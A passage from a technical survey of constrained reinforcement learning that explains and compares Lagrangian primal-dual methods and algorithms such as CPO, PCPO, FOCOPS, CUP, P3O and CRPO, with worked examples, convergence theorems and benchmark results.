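The dual function D(λ) is always convex, so small downhill steps in λ lead to its minimum. Computing each step exactly requires finding the best policy for the current λ, which is a full reinforcement learning problem. Paternain and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum if the learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the best policy at every λ. They justify this assumption by the good performance of such algorithms, but acknowledge that training to convergence before each change in λ could take a prohibitive amount of computation.

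Two-timescale proofs apply when the policy and λ change at the same time, as long as λ changes much more slowly. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Borkar proved in 2005 that λ then converges to its optimal value λ* in an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy alongside a network that predicts returns. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, also raises λ by gradient steps when cost is over the limit. According to Paternain and colleagues, its proof relies on λ changing slowly enough to be treated as a constant in the policy updates.

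"Slowly" here means that the step size for λ, divided by the step size for the policy, must go to zero as training goes on. For example, the policy's step size might shrink as 1/k^0.6 and λ's as 1/k, where k counts the updates. After a million updates, the policy's step size would be about 250 times λ's. A fixed η does not satisfy this condition, and in the worked update above, λ more than doubled after a single update of the policy.

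The policy may not converge even when λ does. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions. The first action lowers the return but must be taken at least half the time. When λ was on the slow timescale, it converged, but the policy kept swinging between always and never taking the first action. The policy converged when the timescales were reversed. Szepesvári was surprised that nearly all two-timescale papers on CMDPs put λ on the slow timescale. However, he had not seen a complete analysis of the reverse order, and he found the oscillations it produced worrying for such a simple problem.

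### When no fixed price works

The route example shows what causes the swings. At λ* = 0.2, both routes have a penalized reward of 8, so every policy maximizes it, from always driving fast to always driving slowly. At λ = 0.19 the robot always takes the fast route, and at λ = 0.21 it always takes the slow one. No fixed λ makes the probability of 5/12 the only maximizer of the penalized reward, even though the duality gap is zero.

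Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general objection to penalties in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves among three places, R0, R1 and R2. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either it can stay or return to R0. Choosing between the two available actions by a coin flip is optimal, and the agent then spends exactly a third of its time at each place.

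A penalized version of the problem gives a reward of 1 per step at R0, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at R0, the most possible under the rules. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at R1 forever, and it stays at R2 forever if λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁. If both weights equal 1, every policy gets the same reward, so the optimal policy maximizes it but cannot be distinguished from the others.

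Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread, because under fixed weights a random policy can at best tie with a deterministic one.

How much the tie matters depends on the problem. Szepesvári cites a textbook result that a finite CMDP with n limits always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most n states, so one state is enough when there is a single cost limit. If that state is a fork that the robot reaches in every episode, as in the route example, the tied policies can have very different costs. If the robot rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, there may be no state that matters so much, and a fixed multiplier could bring the cost close to the limit without any randomization.

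Calvo-Fullana and colleagues answer their own objection by letting the weights keep changing. They prove that if the agent always follows an optimal policy for the current λ, and λ follows the usual update rule, the agent's long-run behaviour satisfies the limits with probability one. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far a single step can be from the required average. None of the individual policies has to be feasible. In the three-place example, the agent alternates between never staying at R1 and always staying there, and over time spends a third of its steps there.

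This guarantee no longer holds if someone stops the process and deploys the latest policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make λ an input to the policy, train the policy for many values of λ, and keep updating λ after deployment. They tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. In the three-place problem, an ordinary primal-dual method also met its requirements on average, but its temporary violations were larger because the policy adapted slowly. After the multiplier passed the switching point at about 382,000 rollouts, the policy took roughly 8,000 more to relearn the other behaviour.

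### Averages and final policies

A designer who doesn't want to adjust λ after deployment can save all the policies from training and choose one at random for each episode. Many of the finite-time guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to this mixture or to the average cost over training. The policies must be stored separately because averaging their networks' parameters does not generally average their behaviour.

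Guarantees of this kind are still the first to be proved in harder settings. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average loss of reward and the average violation for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent treats its last few observations and actions as the state. The proof requires the influence of older observations to fade by a fixed fraction κ at each step. Forgetting them then causes an error of at most 2(1−κ)^l/(1−γ)², where l is the number of remembered actions. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the agent must remember 94 actions to reduce this bound to 1. Even with only two possible observations and two actions, there are about 10⁵⁷ such memories, so the theorem is informative only when influence fades quickly or γ is lower.

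In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that averages hide oscillation, that convergence in the limit allows any amount of overshoot in finite time, and that two-timescale algorithms are hard to tune. They proved that the last policy, or "last iterate", converges for two algorithms that update the policy and λ together with the same step size. The first, RPG-PD, adds two terms to L: τ times the entropy of the policy, which rewards randomness, and τλ²/2, which discourages a large λ.

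Entropy breaks the ties. In the route example with τ = 1, the best probability p of driving fast satisfies

ln(p/(1−p)) = 12 − 60λ.

A multiplier of 0.2 now gives p = 1/2, and one of about 0.206 gives p = 5/12, so a fixed multiplier can produce the random policy that it could not produce before. The term in λ also makes the cost at the new solution exceed the limit by τλ, which is about 0.2 here.

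A smaller τ reduces these distortions but makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier λ. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.21 lowers p from 0.5 to 0.35 when τ is 1, and to 0.002 when τ is 0.1. Greater accuracy therefore requires more, smaller steps. Ding and colleagues' second algorithm, OPG-PD, uses optimistic gradients, which means it predicts the next gradient from the previous one. In theory it converges much faster, at a rate that depends on the problem.

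Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, compare the known rates by the number of policy gradient evaluations needed to reduce both the loss of return and the constraint violation to ε. They note that OPG-PD's fast rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. The comparison omits logarithmic factors and covers policies that store separate probabilities for each state.

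| Method | Evaluations needed | Increase when ε falls tenfold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | 1/ε¹⁰ | ten billion times | episodes of fixed length |
| RPG-PD, 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | a million times | one limit; every state a possible starting state |
| New method, 2026, one policy step per change in λ | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times | finite states and actions |
| The same, from a well-trained first policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | about 3,200 times | finite states and actions |
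| New method, 2026, with a policy trained anew for each λ | 1/ε² | 100 times | an inner training loop |

The requirement that episodes can start in any state is hard to meet in practice. A walking robot, for example, would have to begin some episodes in the middle of a fall. Lu and colleagues remove this requirement with a new analysis of an algorithm that also uses an entropy term for the policy and a penalty on λ. They also connect the rates in the last two rows. With K policy steps per change in λ, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which is 3.5 for one step and 2.375 for three. On a problem with one state and two actions, an older primal-dual method kept oscillating, while a version of their algorithm reached the optimum with no constraint violation.

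Their results extend to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. The features must keep the approximation error on the order of ε⁴, or about 0.0001 when the target ε is 0.1. The corresponding theorem of Ding and colleagues requires an error on the order of ε⁸. Theorems for more general policies exist, but some assume a condition on the policy's gradients that fails even in the log-linear case. The deep networks in PPO-Lagrangian learn their own features, and nobody can check in advance how good those features will be.

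### No violation at all

Most of these theorems permit a violation of up to ε. Removing it requires a safety margin, so the algorithm uses a limit slightly below d, chosen so that its error cannot push the cost above d. In the route example, lowering the limit from 25 to 24 would reduce the return by 0.2, because λ* is 0.2.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) prove that the margin need not slow learning much. Their algorithm finds a policy with no violation and a return within ε of the best from about 1/ε² samples, where the best earlier result needed about 1/ε⁵. Cutting ε tenfold takes 100 times as many samples instead of 100,000. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair, and it needs a simulator that can produce the next state for any pair. It averages the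 tables from all training rounds and derives a single policy from the average, which avoids storing a mixture of policies.

Ding and colleagues also obtain zero violation for the last policy by tightening the limit. In both cases the guarantee applies only to the last policy, and earlier policies may exceed the limit by any amount.

### The end of training and each update

These theorems concern the final policy or an average over the run, whereas CPO's bound applies after every update. Part of CPO's argument also applies to TRPO-Lagrangian, because the inequality that bounds the surrogate's error holds for any new policy in the trust region. But TRPO-Lagrangian lacks CPO's requirement that the surrogate cost be at most d, so several updates in a row can raise the cost before λ is large enough to stop the increase.

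The Lagrangian theorems establish that training approaches the best feasible policy, and several of them state how fast. Bai and colleagues note that the original papers on CPO and RCPO give no convergence rates. A last-iterate theorem is the relevant guarantee when a robot learns in a simulator and only its final policy runs on a real machine, but a robot that learns on the real machine needs a bound on each update. PPO-Lagrangian as people run it, with a deep network, noisy estimates and a fixed η, does not meet the conditions of either kind of result. Spoor and colleagues write that automatic updates of λ do not guarantee that the policy stays within the cost limit.

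## Projection and first-order algorithms

CPO has a bound on every update, but it needs second derivatives, a line search and a separate recovery step. PPO-Lagrangian needs only gradients and has no such bound. Between 2020 and 2022, five research groups proposed algorithms meant to combine a theoretical guarantee with a simpler update. The algorithms differ most in how they set the weight on cost. Two of them, FOCOPS and CUP, learn a multiplier during training, as the Lagrangian methods do.

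### PCPO: a reward step and a projection

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split CPO's update into two steps. Their algorithm, PCPO, first maximizes the surrogate return within the trust region, as TRPO does, without applying the cost limit d. It then searches for the policy closest to this intermediate one whose surrogate cost is at most d. The distance can be the average KL divergence between the policies or the Euclidean distance between their parameters.

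With CPO's linear and quadratic approximations, both problems have closed-form solutions. The reward step is

u = √(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g)) H⁻¹g,

and the complete update is

x = u − max(0, (c + bᵀu)/(bᵀM⁻¹b)) M⁻¹b,

where M is H for the KL projection and the identity matrix for the Euclidean one. The quantity c + bᵀu is the predicted excess over the limit after the reward step. If it is negative, there is nothing to correct, and the update is the same as TRPO's.

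The earlier two-parameter example shows how this differs from CPO. In that example, δ is 0.01, the limit is 25, and the gradients are g = (30, 40) for return and b = (0, 50) for cost. H is the identity matrix, so the two projections are the same.

| Current cost | CPO step | PCPO step | Change in return, CPO | Change in return, PCPO | New cost, CPO | New cost, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
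| 17 | (0.085, 0.113) | (0.085, 0.113) | +7.1 | +7.1 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 22 | (0.128, 0.060) | (0.085, 0.060) | +6.2 | +4.9 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | (0.141, 0) | (0.085, 0) | +4.2 | +2.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | (0.100, −0.100) | (0.085, −0.100) | −1.0 | −1.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 33 | (0, −0.141) | (0.085, −0.160) | −5.7 | −3.9 | 25.9 | 25 |

At a cost of 25, the limit rules out any increase in the second parameter, so CPO uses the whole trust region to raise the first. PCPO's reward step raises the first parameter by only 0.085, and the projection then cancels the rise in the second without raising the first any further. PCPO therefore gains 2.5, compared with 4.2 for CPO, at the same predicted cost. *CSPO* describes this smaller gain as a drawback of PCPO's simpler update, which enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

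The comparison changes when the policy is far over the limit. At a cost of 33, CPO has to take a recovery step. PCPO returns to the limit in one update and still raises the first parameter, but its step has a KL divergence of about 0.016, which is outside the trust region. At a cost of 50, PCPO's step would be (0.085, −0.5), with a KL divergence of 0.13. CPO would need three recovery steps to satisfy the constraint again, each with fresh data. PCPO would use one set of gradients for a step more than three times as long as the trust region's radius.

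When the current policy is feasible, Yang and colleagues prove the same bounds for the KL projection as Achiam and colleagues proved for CPO. Projecting onto a convex set does not move a policy further from any point in the set, so the new policy stays within δ of the current one and CPO's inequality applies. The surrogate constraint is linear in the action probabilities, so the set is convex if the policy can be any table of probabilities, but it need not be convex in a network's parameters. The proof also swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence, which is accurate only for small steps.

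They also bound updates from an infeasible policy, which CPO's theorem does not cover when a recovery step is necessary. The bound has the same form, with δ replaced by

δ + (excess over the limit)²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b).

In the example, this multiplies the permitted violation by 1.5 at a cost of 33 and by 3.7 at a cost of 50.

In practice, PCPO makes the same approximations as CPO and has no line search to catch the resulting errors. Yang and colleagues used a trust region of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the two-parameter example, for PCPO and every algorithm they compared it with. They argue that the linear approximation of the constraint is accurate enough for small steps.

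The choice of projection matters when the parameters interact. Suppose the off-diagonal entries of H are 0.5 and the current cost is 25. The Euclidean projection lowers only the second parameter, and the update increases the return by 1.4. The KL projection also raises the first parameter to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of the intermediate policy, and the update increases the return by 3.1.

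The two versions can also stop in different places. Yang and colleagues prove that the KL version stops on the limit only where g is a multiple of b, so that no small change can raise the return without raising the cost. The Euclidean version stops there where H⁻¹g is a multiple of b. With the same H and g = (20, 40), its reward step changes only the second parameter and the projection undoes it, even though raising the first parameter would increase the return without raising the cost. However, Yang and colleagues also give a non-convex problem in which the KL version stops at a local optimum while the Euclidean version keeps improving.

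The KL projection also depends on a good estimate of H⁻¹b. In a simulated traffic-light task, it violated the constraint more than TRPO, which does not enforce the limit. Yang and colleagues traced this to the conjugate gradient method, whose estimate of H⁻¹b was still far off after 10 iterations. With 20 iterations, both the error and the violation fell.

### FOCOPS: fitting a network to the best policy

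Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start from the same trust-region problem as CPO, but let the solution be any policy at all, whether or not a network can represent it. This makes the problem convex, because the surrogates are linear in the action probabilities and the KL divergence is convex. It also splits into a separate problem for each state, and the solution is

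π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) × exp((A_r − λA_c)/T) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The price of cost is λ, and T is the multiplier for the trust region, often called a temperature. (Zhang and colleagues write ν for the price and λ for the temperature.)

For example, suppose a robot drives fast or slowly with equal probability in some state. Driving fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and driving slowly has −1 and −2. With a temperature of T = 1.5, the best new policy drives fast with probability 0.69 if λ is 0.2, 0.5 if λ is 0.5, and 0.31 if λ is 0.8. A lower temperature would move the first and last probabilities further from 0.5.

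FOCOPS then moves the network towards π* by gradient descent on the average KL divergence between them. Written out, and leaving aside a constant, this divergence is

average KL from π_k − (1/T) × surrogate for A_r − λA_c.

The fitting step in FOCOPS is equivalent to maximizing the surrogate for reward minus λ times cost, with a penalty of T times the KL divergence from the current policy. Schulman and colleagues had already tested PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping, and FOCOPS applies that version to the Lagrangian objective.

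CPO's bound on the cost after an update also applies to the ideal policy π*, provided that the current policy is feasible and that λ and T are the exact multipliers, but no theorem covers the fitted network. The formula for π* eliminates two of CPO's sources of error, the linear and quadratic approximations and the approximate matrix inversion, leaving only sampling error. Zhang and colleagues say this of FOCOPS, but the practical algorithm adds other errors.

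One of them comes from the multipliers. Computing the multipliers exactly requires Z(s), a sum or integral over all actions that is often impractical to evaluate, so FOCOPS fixes the temperature T during training at a value found by trial. A fixed temperature does not guarantee any particular trust region. In the driving example with λ = 0.2, the KL divergence of π* from the current policy is 0.074, while some of the original experiments used a limit of 0.02. Meeting that limit would require a temperature of about 3. FOCOPS compensates by leaving out states where the network has already moved more than δ, and by ending the update when the average divergence exceeds δ.

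For the price, Zhang and colleagues derive the slope of the dual function with respect to λ. Apart from scaling, it is

d − J_C(π_k) − (predicted change in cost from π_k to π*).

They cannot evaluate the last term without π*, and they set it to zero because the two policies are close. The update then becomes

λ ← λ + α(J_C(π_k) − d),

kept between zero and a maximum. This is the rule in PPO-Lagrangian. The discarded term is a forecast of how the coming update will change the cost, and a forecast of this kind is what allows CPO to choose a price that suits the current update. Without it, FOCOPS responds only to the cost it has already measured.

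In their experiments on robots with a speed limit, Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for λ in FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, with an initial value of zero and a step size of 0.01. The theory assumes a feasible starting policy. When a run began with an infeasible one, they relied on the increase in λ to correct it.

### CUP: projection with a learned multiplier

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the inventors of PCPO) addresses a mismatch between CPO's theorem, which is about exact advantages, and most implementations, which use generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE sums one-step prediction errors over future steps with weights (γw)^l, where l counts steps ahead and w is a setting between 0 and 1. Each error is the reward received, plus the discounted predicted value of the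 next state, minus the predicted value of the current one. The estimate relies on the value network's prediction after a single step when w = 0, and on the recorded rewards when w = 1.

The algorithm, CUP, has the same two parts as PCPO, with different surrogates. It first maximizes

GAE surrogate for reward − α√(average KL from π_k),

and then finds the policy closest to the result that satisfies

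GAE surrogate cost + β√(average KL from π_k) ≤ d.

The β term resembles the safety margin in the cautious update that Achiam and colleagues defined before they turned to a trust region. In CUP, the designer chooses the coefficients α and β.

The theoretical contribution is a bound on the error of a GAE surrogate. At w = 0 it reduces to CPO's bound. For other settings, let γ̃ = γ(1−w)/(1−γw). The true cost then exceeds the surrogate cost by at most Kε√(average KL), where

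K = √2·γ̃·(γw(|S|−1) + 1)/((1−γ̃)(1−γ)),

|S| is the number of states and ε is the largest expected one-step error. At γ = 0.99 and w = 0.95, a common setting, K is about 700 × (0.94(|S|−1) + 1). CPO's coefficient at the same γ is 14,000. CUP's is smaller for up to 21 states and larger for any number above that. For a robot with continuous joint angles, |S| is infinite and the bound gives no information. The version of the bound that CUP uses also assumes exact predictions of future cost, although the reason for using GAE is that a value network's predictions are inexact.

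The published theorem on CUP's constraint violation has a further problem. It states an excess over d that is proportional to β, so removing the safety margin would remove the violation. This can't be right in general. With β = 0, the projection requires only that the surrogate cost be at most d, and the earlier robot with the balcony door shows that the true cost can then be much higher. Combining the error bound with the projection's constraint gives a more plausible result:

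J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + (Kε − β) × √(average KL between π_k and π_{k+1}).

A larger β therefore makes the update safer, and a β of at least Kε rules out constraint violation but may allow almost no learning.

CUP avoids second derivatives by solving the projection with gradients. It lowers

KL from the intermediate policy + ν × (surrogate cost − d)

by gradient descent on the policy, and adjusts ν by gradient ascent. Yang and colleagues write the rule for ν as ν ← max(0, ν + η(measured cost − d)), which is again the Lagrangian rule. In the summary of the implementation that accompanies their comparison with CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS, the projection has no β term, so the safety margin is gone.

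PCPO's projection also contains a multiplier, but PCPO computes it from the current batch. In the two-parameter example at a cost of 25, the formula gives 0.0023, just enough to cancel the increase in cost from the reward step. CUP may reach the same point with ν at zero if the policy has been under the limit for some time. Because the measured cost equals the limit, ν stays at zero and the projection does nothing, so the predicted cost after a reward step of the same size rises to 30.7. ν begins to increase only when the next batch shows the violation.

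### P3O: a penalty on the predicted excess

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the constrained update with a single objective that has no constraint:

surrogate return − κ × max(0, surrogate cost − d).

The penalty is zero while the predicted cost is within the limit and grows linearly beyond it. With several costs, the algorithm adds one penalty for each.

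This penalty is appealing because κ only has to be large enough. In the earlier example of a robot with an aggressiveness setting, the cost limit was 25 and the right multiplier was about 0.39. An ordinary penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost brought the cost down to 15, but a penalty of 0.5 per unit of excess gives a cost of exactly 25, and so does a penalty of 10. A penalty of 0.2 is below the right multiplier and gives a cost of 42, whether it applies to all of the cost or only to the excess. A squared penalty on the excess, with a coefficient of 0.5, would give a cost of 25.4, slightly over the limit.

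For the policy update, Zhang and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the constrained problem's largest multiplier. Their proof assumes that the constrained optimum also optimizes the Lagrangian, which holds in convex problems but is not guaranteed for a neural network. When policies tie, κ must be strictly larger than the multiplier.

One such case is the choice between a fast and a slow route, where no fixed weight on each unit of cost makes the best policy the only optimum. At κ = 0.2, which equals the multiplier, every policy that drives fast more often than the best one ties with it. At κ = 0.3, the best policy is the only optimum. A fixed penalty can achieve this because it applies to the policy's expected cost, not to each unit of cost separately.

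A very large κ would satisfy the theorem but could make the penalty estimate less accurate. The exact penalty depends on the states the new policy would visit, but P3O has to use states the old policy visited. The resulting error can grow in proportion to κ, the number of costs and the square root of the KL divergence between the policies. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe two ways to set κ. The algorithm can multiply κ by a fixed factor at each gradient step, up to a maximum, or rescale the advantages to a standard range and use the same κ throughout. Neither method adjusts κ to the measured cost.

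Instead of using a trust region, P3O clips both surrogates as PPO does. It clips the cost surrogate pessimistically, so once an action that lowers cost has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely does not reduce the predicted cost further. The objective needs only gradients and works from an infeasible starting policy, whereas the logarithmic barrier used as a penalty in the earlier Interior-point Policy Optimization requires a feasible one. As in PPO, clipping does not enforce a limit on how much the policy changes, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove a bound on the cost after an update.

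### CRPO: reward steps and cost steps

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) switches between increasing return and reducing cost instead of combining them in one objective. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most d + η, where d is the cost limit and η is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to increase return and ignores cost. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce cost and ignores return. When several costs are over their limits, it may choose any of them to reduce. The steps can come from TRPO, PPO or any other policy optimizer.

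Xu and colleagues argue that CRPO's rule reacts faster than a multiplier, which can stay high long after the policy has become feasible. CRPO instead returns to maximizing reward at the next iteration.

They prove convergence for natural policy gradient steps, which follow TRPO's direction H⁻¹g. The output is a policy drawn at random from all those at which the algorithm took a reward step. With a separate parameter for each state and action, both its expected loss of return and its expected violation are at most of order

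√(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 × √N),

where |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of iterations.

The bound on violation follows almost directly from the rule, since every policy in the draw had an estimated cost of at most d + η. It is harder to show that the algorithm doesn't use up its iterations on cost steps. A cost step taken above d + η brings the policy closer, on the whole, to every feasible policy, including the best one, so the algorithm can't take too many such steps. The proof then shows that either the algorithm takes enough reward steps to converge, or the policies in the draw are already as good on average as the best feasible policy.

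Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many iterations. The theorem also requires each iteration to estimate costs and returns more accurately, using an inner loop with roughly as many steps as the whole run has iterations. The total work therefore grows by a factor of about 10,000. For 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the bound falls to 1 after 400 million iterations, ignoring constant factors.

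A second theorem covers policies computed by a network with one hidden layer, where only the first layer's weights are trained. It adds an error proportional to m^(−1/8), where m is the layer's width, so halving this error takes a network 256 times as wide. At γ = 0.99, m^(−1/8) is multiplied by 100,000, so reducing the error to 1 would take a width of about 10⁴⁰, again ignoring constants. Xu and colleagues point out that CRPO's violation shrinks as 1/√N in this setting, compared with 1/N^(1/4) for an earlier primal-dual method.

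Neither theorem bounds the cost of policies excluded from the draw. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.5, a full TRPO step for reward raises the cost by 5.7, and a full step for cost lowers it by 7.1. If the gradients stay the same, the cost keeps moving within about 18 to 31. A fixed trust region allows these swings, while the step size used in the theory prevents them by shrinking as 1/√N.

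### Where the weight on cost comes from

In the same example, CRPO takes four cost steps for every five reward steps in the long run. The two gradients have equal length, so the combined direction is g − 0.8b. CPO moves in the same direction when the cost is exactly at the limit, where its multiplier is 0.80. CRPO therefore gives cost the same weight on average, without using a multiplier.

The other algorithms reach the same weight in different ways. At the limit, PCPO's projection subtracts 0.8 units of the cost gradient for each unit of the reward gradient. P3O's weight switches between 0 and κ as its gradient steps cross the limit, and with κ = 1 the weight is nonzero 80% of the time. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian can hold the cost steady only if λ is 0.8, and CUP only if ν has the equivalent value. In a real run the gradients change continually, so in practice the algorithms differ in how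 soon each reaches the new weight.

| Algorithm | Update | Weight on cost | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | trust-region step with the limit as a constraint | computed from each batch | each exact update, except recovery steps |
| PCPO | TRPO step, then projection | computed from each batch | each exact update, for a convex constraint set |
| FOCOPS | gradient steps towards the ideal policy | learned during training | the ideal policy, not the network |
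| CUP | gradient steps for reward, then for projection | learned during training | each exact update, for a small number of states |
| P3O | clipped gradient steps with a penalty on excess cost | 0 or κ, depending on predicted cost | equivalence of the penalized and constrained updates |
| CRPO | a reward step or a cost step | none, but the mix of steps has the same effect | a random draw from nearly feasible policies |
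| PPO-Lagrangian | clipped gradient steps on the combined advantage | learned during training | nothing for the algorithm as run |

Researchers often divide these algorithms into Lagrangian baselines and methods derived from theory. That division groups FOCOPS and CUP with CPO, although the way they set the weight on cost is closer to PPO-Lagrangian's. Labels also vary between papers. Xu and colleagues list CPO and PCPO among primal-dual methods, while Zhang and colleagues, in the P3O paper, call CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS primal methods and reserve "primal-dual" for algorithms such as RCPO.

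The common objections to Lagrangian methods therefore apply to FOCOPS and CUP as well. Their multipliers respond late, carry over the effects of earlier violations and depend on a manually chosen step size. The P3O paper reports that both PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are somewhat sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. The bound for FOCOPS doesn't resolve these objections, because it assumes the exact multiplier and the practical algorithm uses a learned one.

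If FOCOPS scores higher than PPO-Lagrangian, the rule for setting the multiplier λ is unlikely to be the reason, since both use the same one. They differ in how they limit the change of policy: FOCOPS uses a KL penalty and early stopping, while PPO-Lagrangian uses clipping. They also differ in details such as the cap on λ, which was 2 for FOCOPS and 1 for PPO-Lagrangian in the speed-limit experiments. If FOCOPS or CUP, which learn the multiplier, scores higher than CPO, which solves for it at every update, the result favors the Lagrangian approach and should not be counted as a success for theoretically derived methods over Lagrangian ones.

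## Experiments by the authors of new algorithms

The bounds for CPO and its successors cover idealized updates, so the papers that introduce these algorithms also report experiments on how well the practical versions keep to a cost limit. Most of these experiments include a Lagrangian baseline, and the new algorithm usually does better. But the researchers proposing the algorithm choose the tasks, the measure of safety and the baseline's settings, and all three affect the size of the lead.

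### CPO against a learned multiplier

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather, with three robot bodies: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. They ran every combination except the humanoid in Gather, with 5 seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other bodies. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. For the humanoid, the circle had a radius of 10 and the strip reached 2.5 to either side of the center. The cost limit was 5 for the point mass and 10 for the ant and the humanoid. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The cost limit was 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant.

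The baseline was a primal-dual method close to what is now called TRPO-Lagrangian. It used the same networks, trust region and line search as CPO, and differed only in learning its multiplier during training, starting from zero. Achiam and colleagues tried constant learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which did better.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly on it with the point mass. The baseline usually ended with a feasible policy, but during training its cost was often well above or well below the limit. In Ant-Circle, the baseline roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. CPO controlled the cost better than the baseline without getting a lower return.

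Achiam and colleagues also started the multiplier at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks. This kept the policy safe but could greatly reduce the return. It was hardly a fair test of a cautious start, because the multiplier was in effect a fixed penalty of 1,000. In Point-Circle the cost can be at most 5 below the limit, so a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the multiplier by at most 0.05 per update. Returning to zero would take at least 20,000 updates, or a billion environment steps.

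Except in Point-Gather, the published curves show the shaped cost, which includes CPO's added safety margin. CPO and the primal-dual baseline both trained on the shaped cost, so the comparison between them is fair, but the curves do not show how often the robots were actually in unsafe states. A separate test, which did not include the baseline, measured CPO's true cost. Without shaping, the true cost came close to the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining violation.

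Another experiment compared CPO with TRPO under a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 had almost no effect, and the ant maximized reward while incurring a very high cost. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A usable penalty may well exist between 1 and 5, but a designer would have to search for it. The failure at 5 does not carry over directly to Lagrangian methods, because the fixed penalty applied from the first update, before the ant could run, whereas a multiplier that starts at zero lets the ant learn to run first.

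### Final policies and violations during training

Researchers who developed the next algorithms compared them mainly with CPO. Yang and colleagues reported that PCPO matched or beat earlier methods in both return and constraint satisfaction on every task they tried. Zhang and colleagues reported that FOCOPS outperformed CPO while approximately satisfying the constraint. More recent papers have many tasks in common, which they take from Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robots. Its locomotion tasks reward distance and penalize high speed, and its navigation tasks reward reaching a goal and penalize contact with hazards.

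Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight of these tasks, using 5 seeds and 10 million steps per run. They measured the final policy's return and cost, and the total violation during training, which is the sum of the excess over the limit across all updates. TRPO-Lagrangian is the most informative baseline because it also uses a trust region.

| Task | Return (cost), C-TRPO | Return (cost), TRPO-Lagrangian | Total violation, C-TRPO | Total violation, CPO | Total violation, TRPO-Lagrangian |
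|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 (18.8) | 3,002 (20.8) | 244 | 1,324 | 2,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 (20.0) | 2,879 (25.0) | 105 | 1,142 | 2,547 |
| Humanoid | 5,513 (12.2) | 5,327 (22.0) | 186 | 117 | 1,110 |
| Hopper | 1,669 (20.4) | 701 (13.7) | 1,056 | 3,568 | 6,076 |
| CarButton | 1.0 (36.8) | 0.0 (24.4) | 6,300 | 6,067 | 10,343 |
| PointGoal | 20.9 (29.6) | 18.5 (28.4) | 2,460 | 2,532 | 4,095 |
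| RacecarCircle | 30.3 (21.7) | 34.6 (20.6) | 1,466 | 2,247 | 4,890 |
| PointPush | 0.9 (27.1) | 2.7 (13.7) | 2,626 | 2,701 | 2,828 |

Neither method's final policies were clearly better. C-TRPO earned more reward on five tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian on three. C-TRPO's final policy exceeded the usual limit of 25 for these tasks on three of them, and TRPO-Lagrangian's exceeded it on one.

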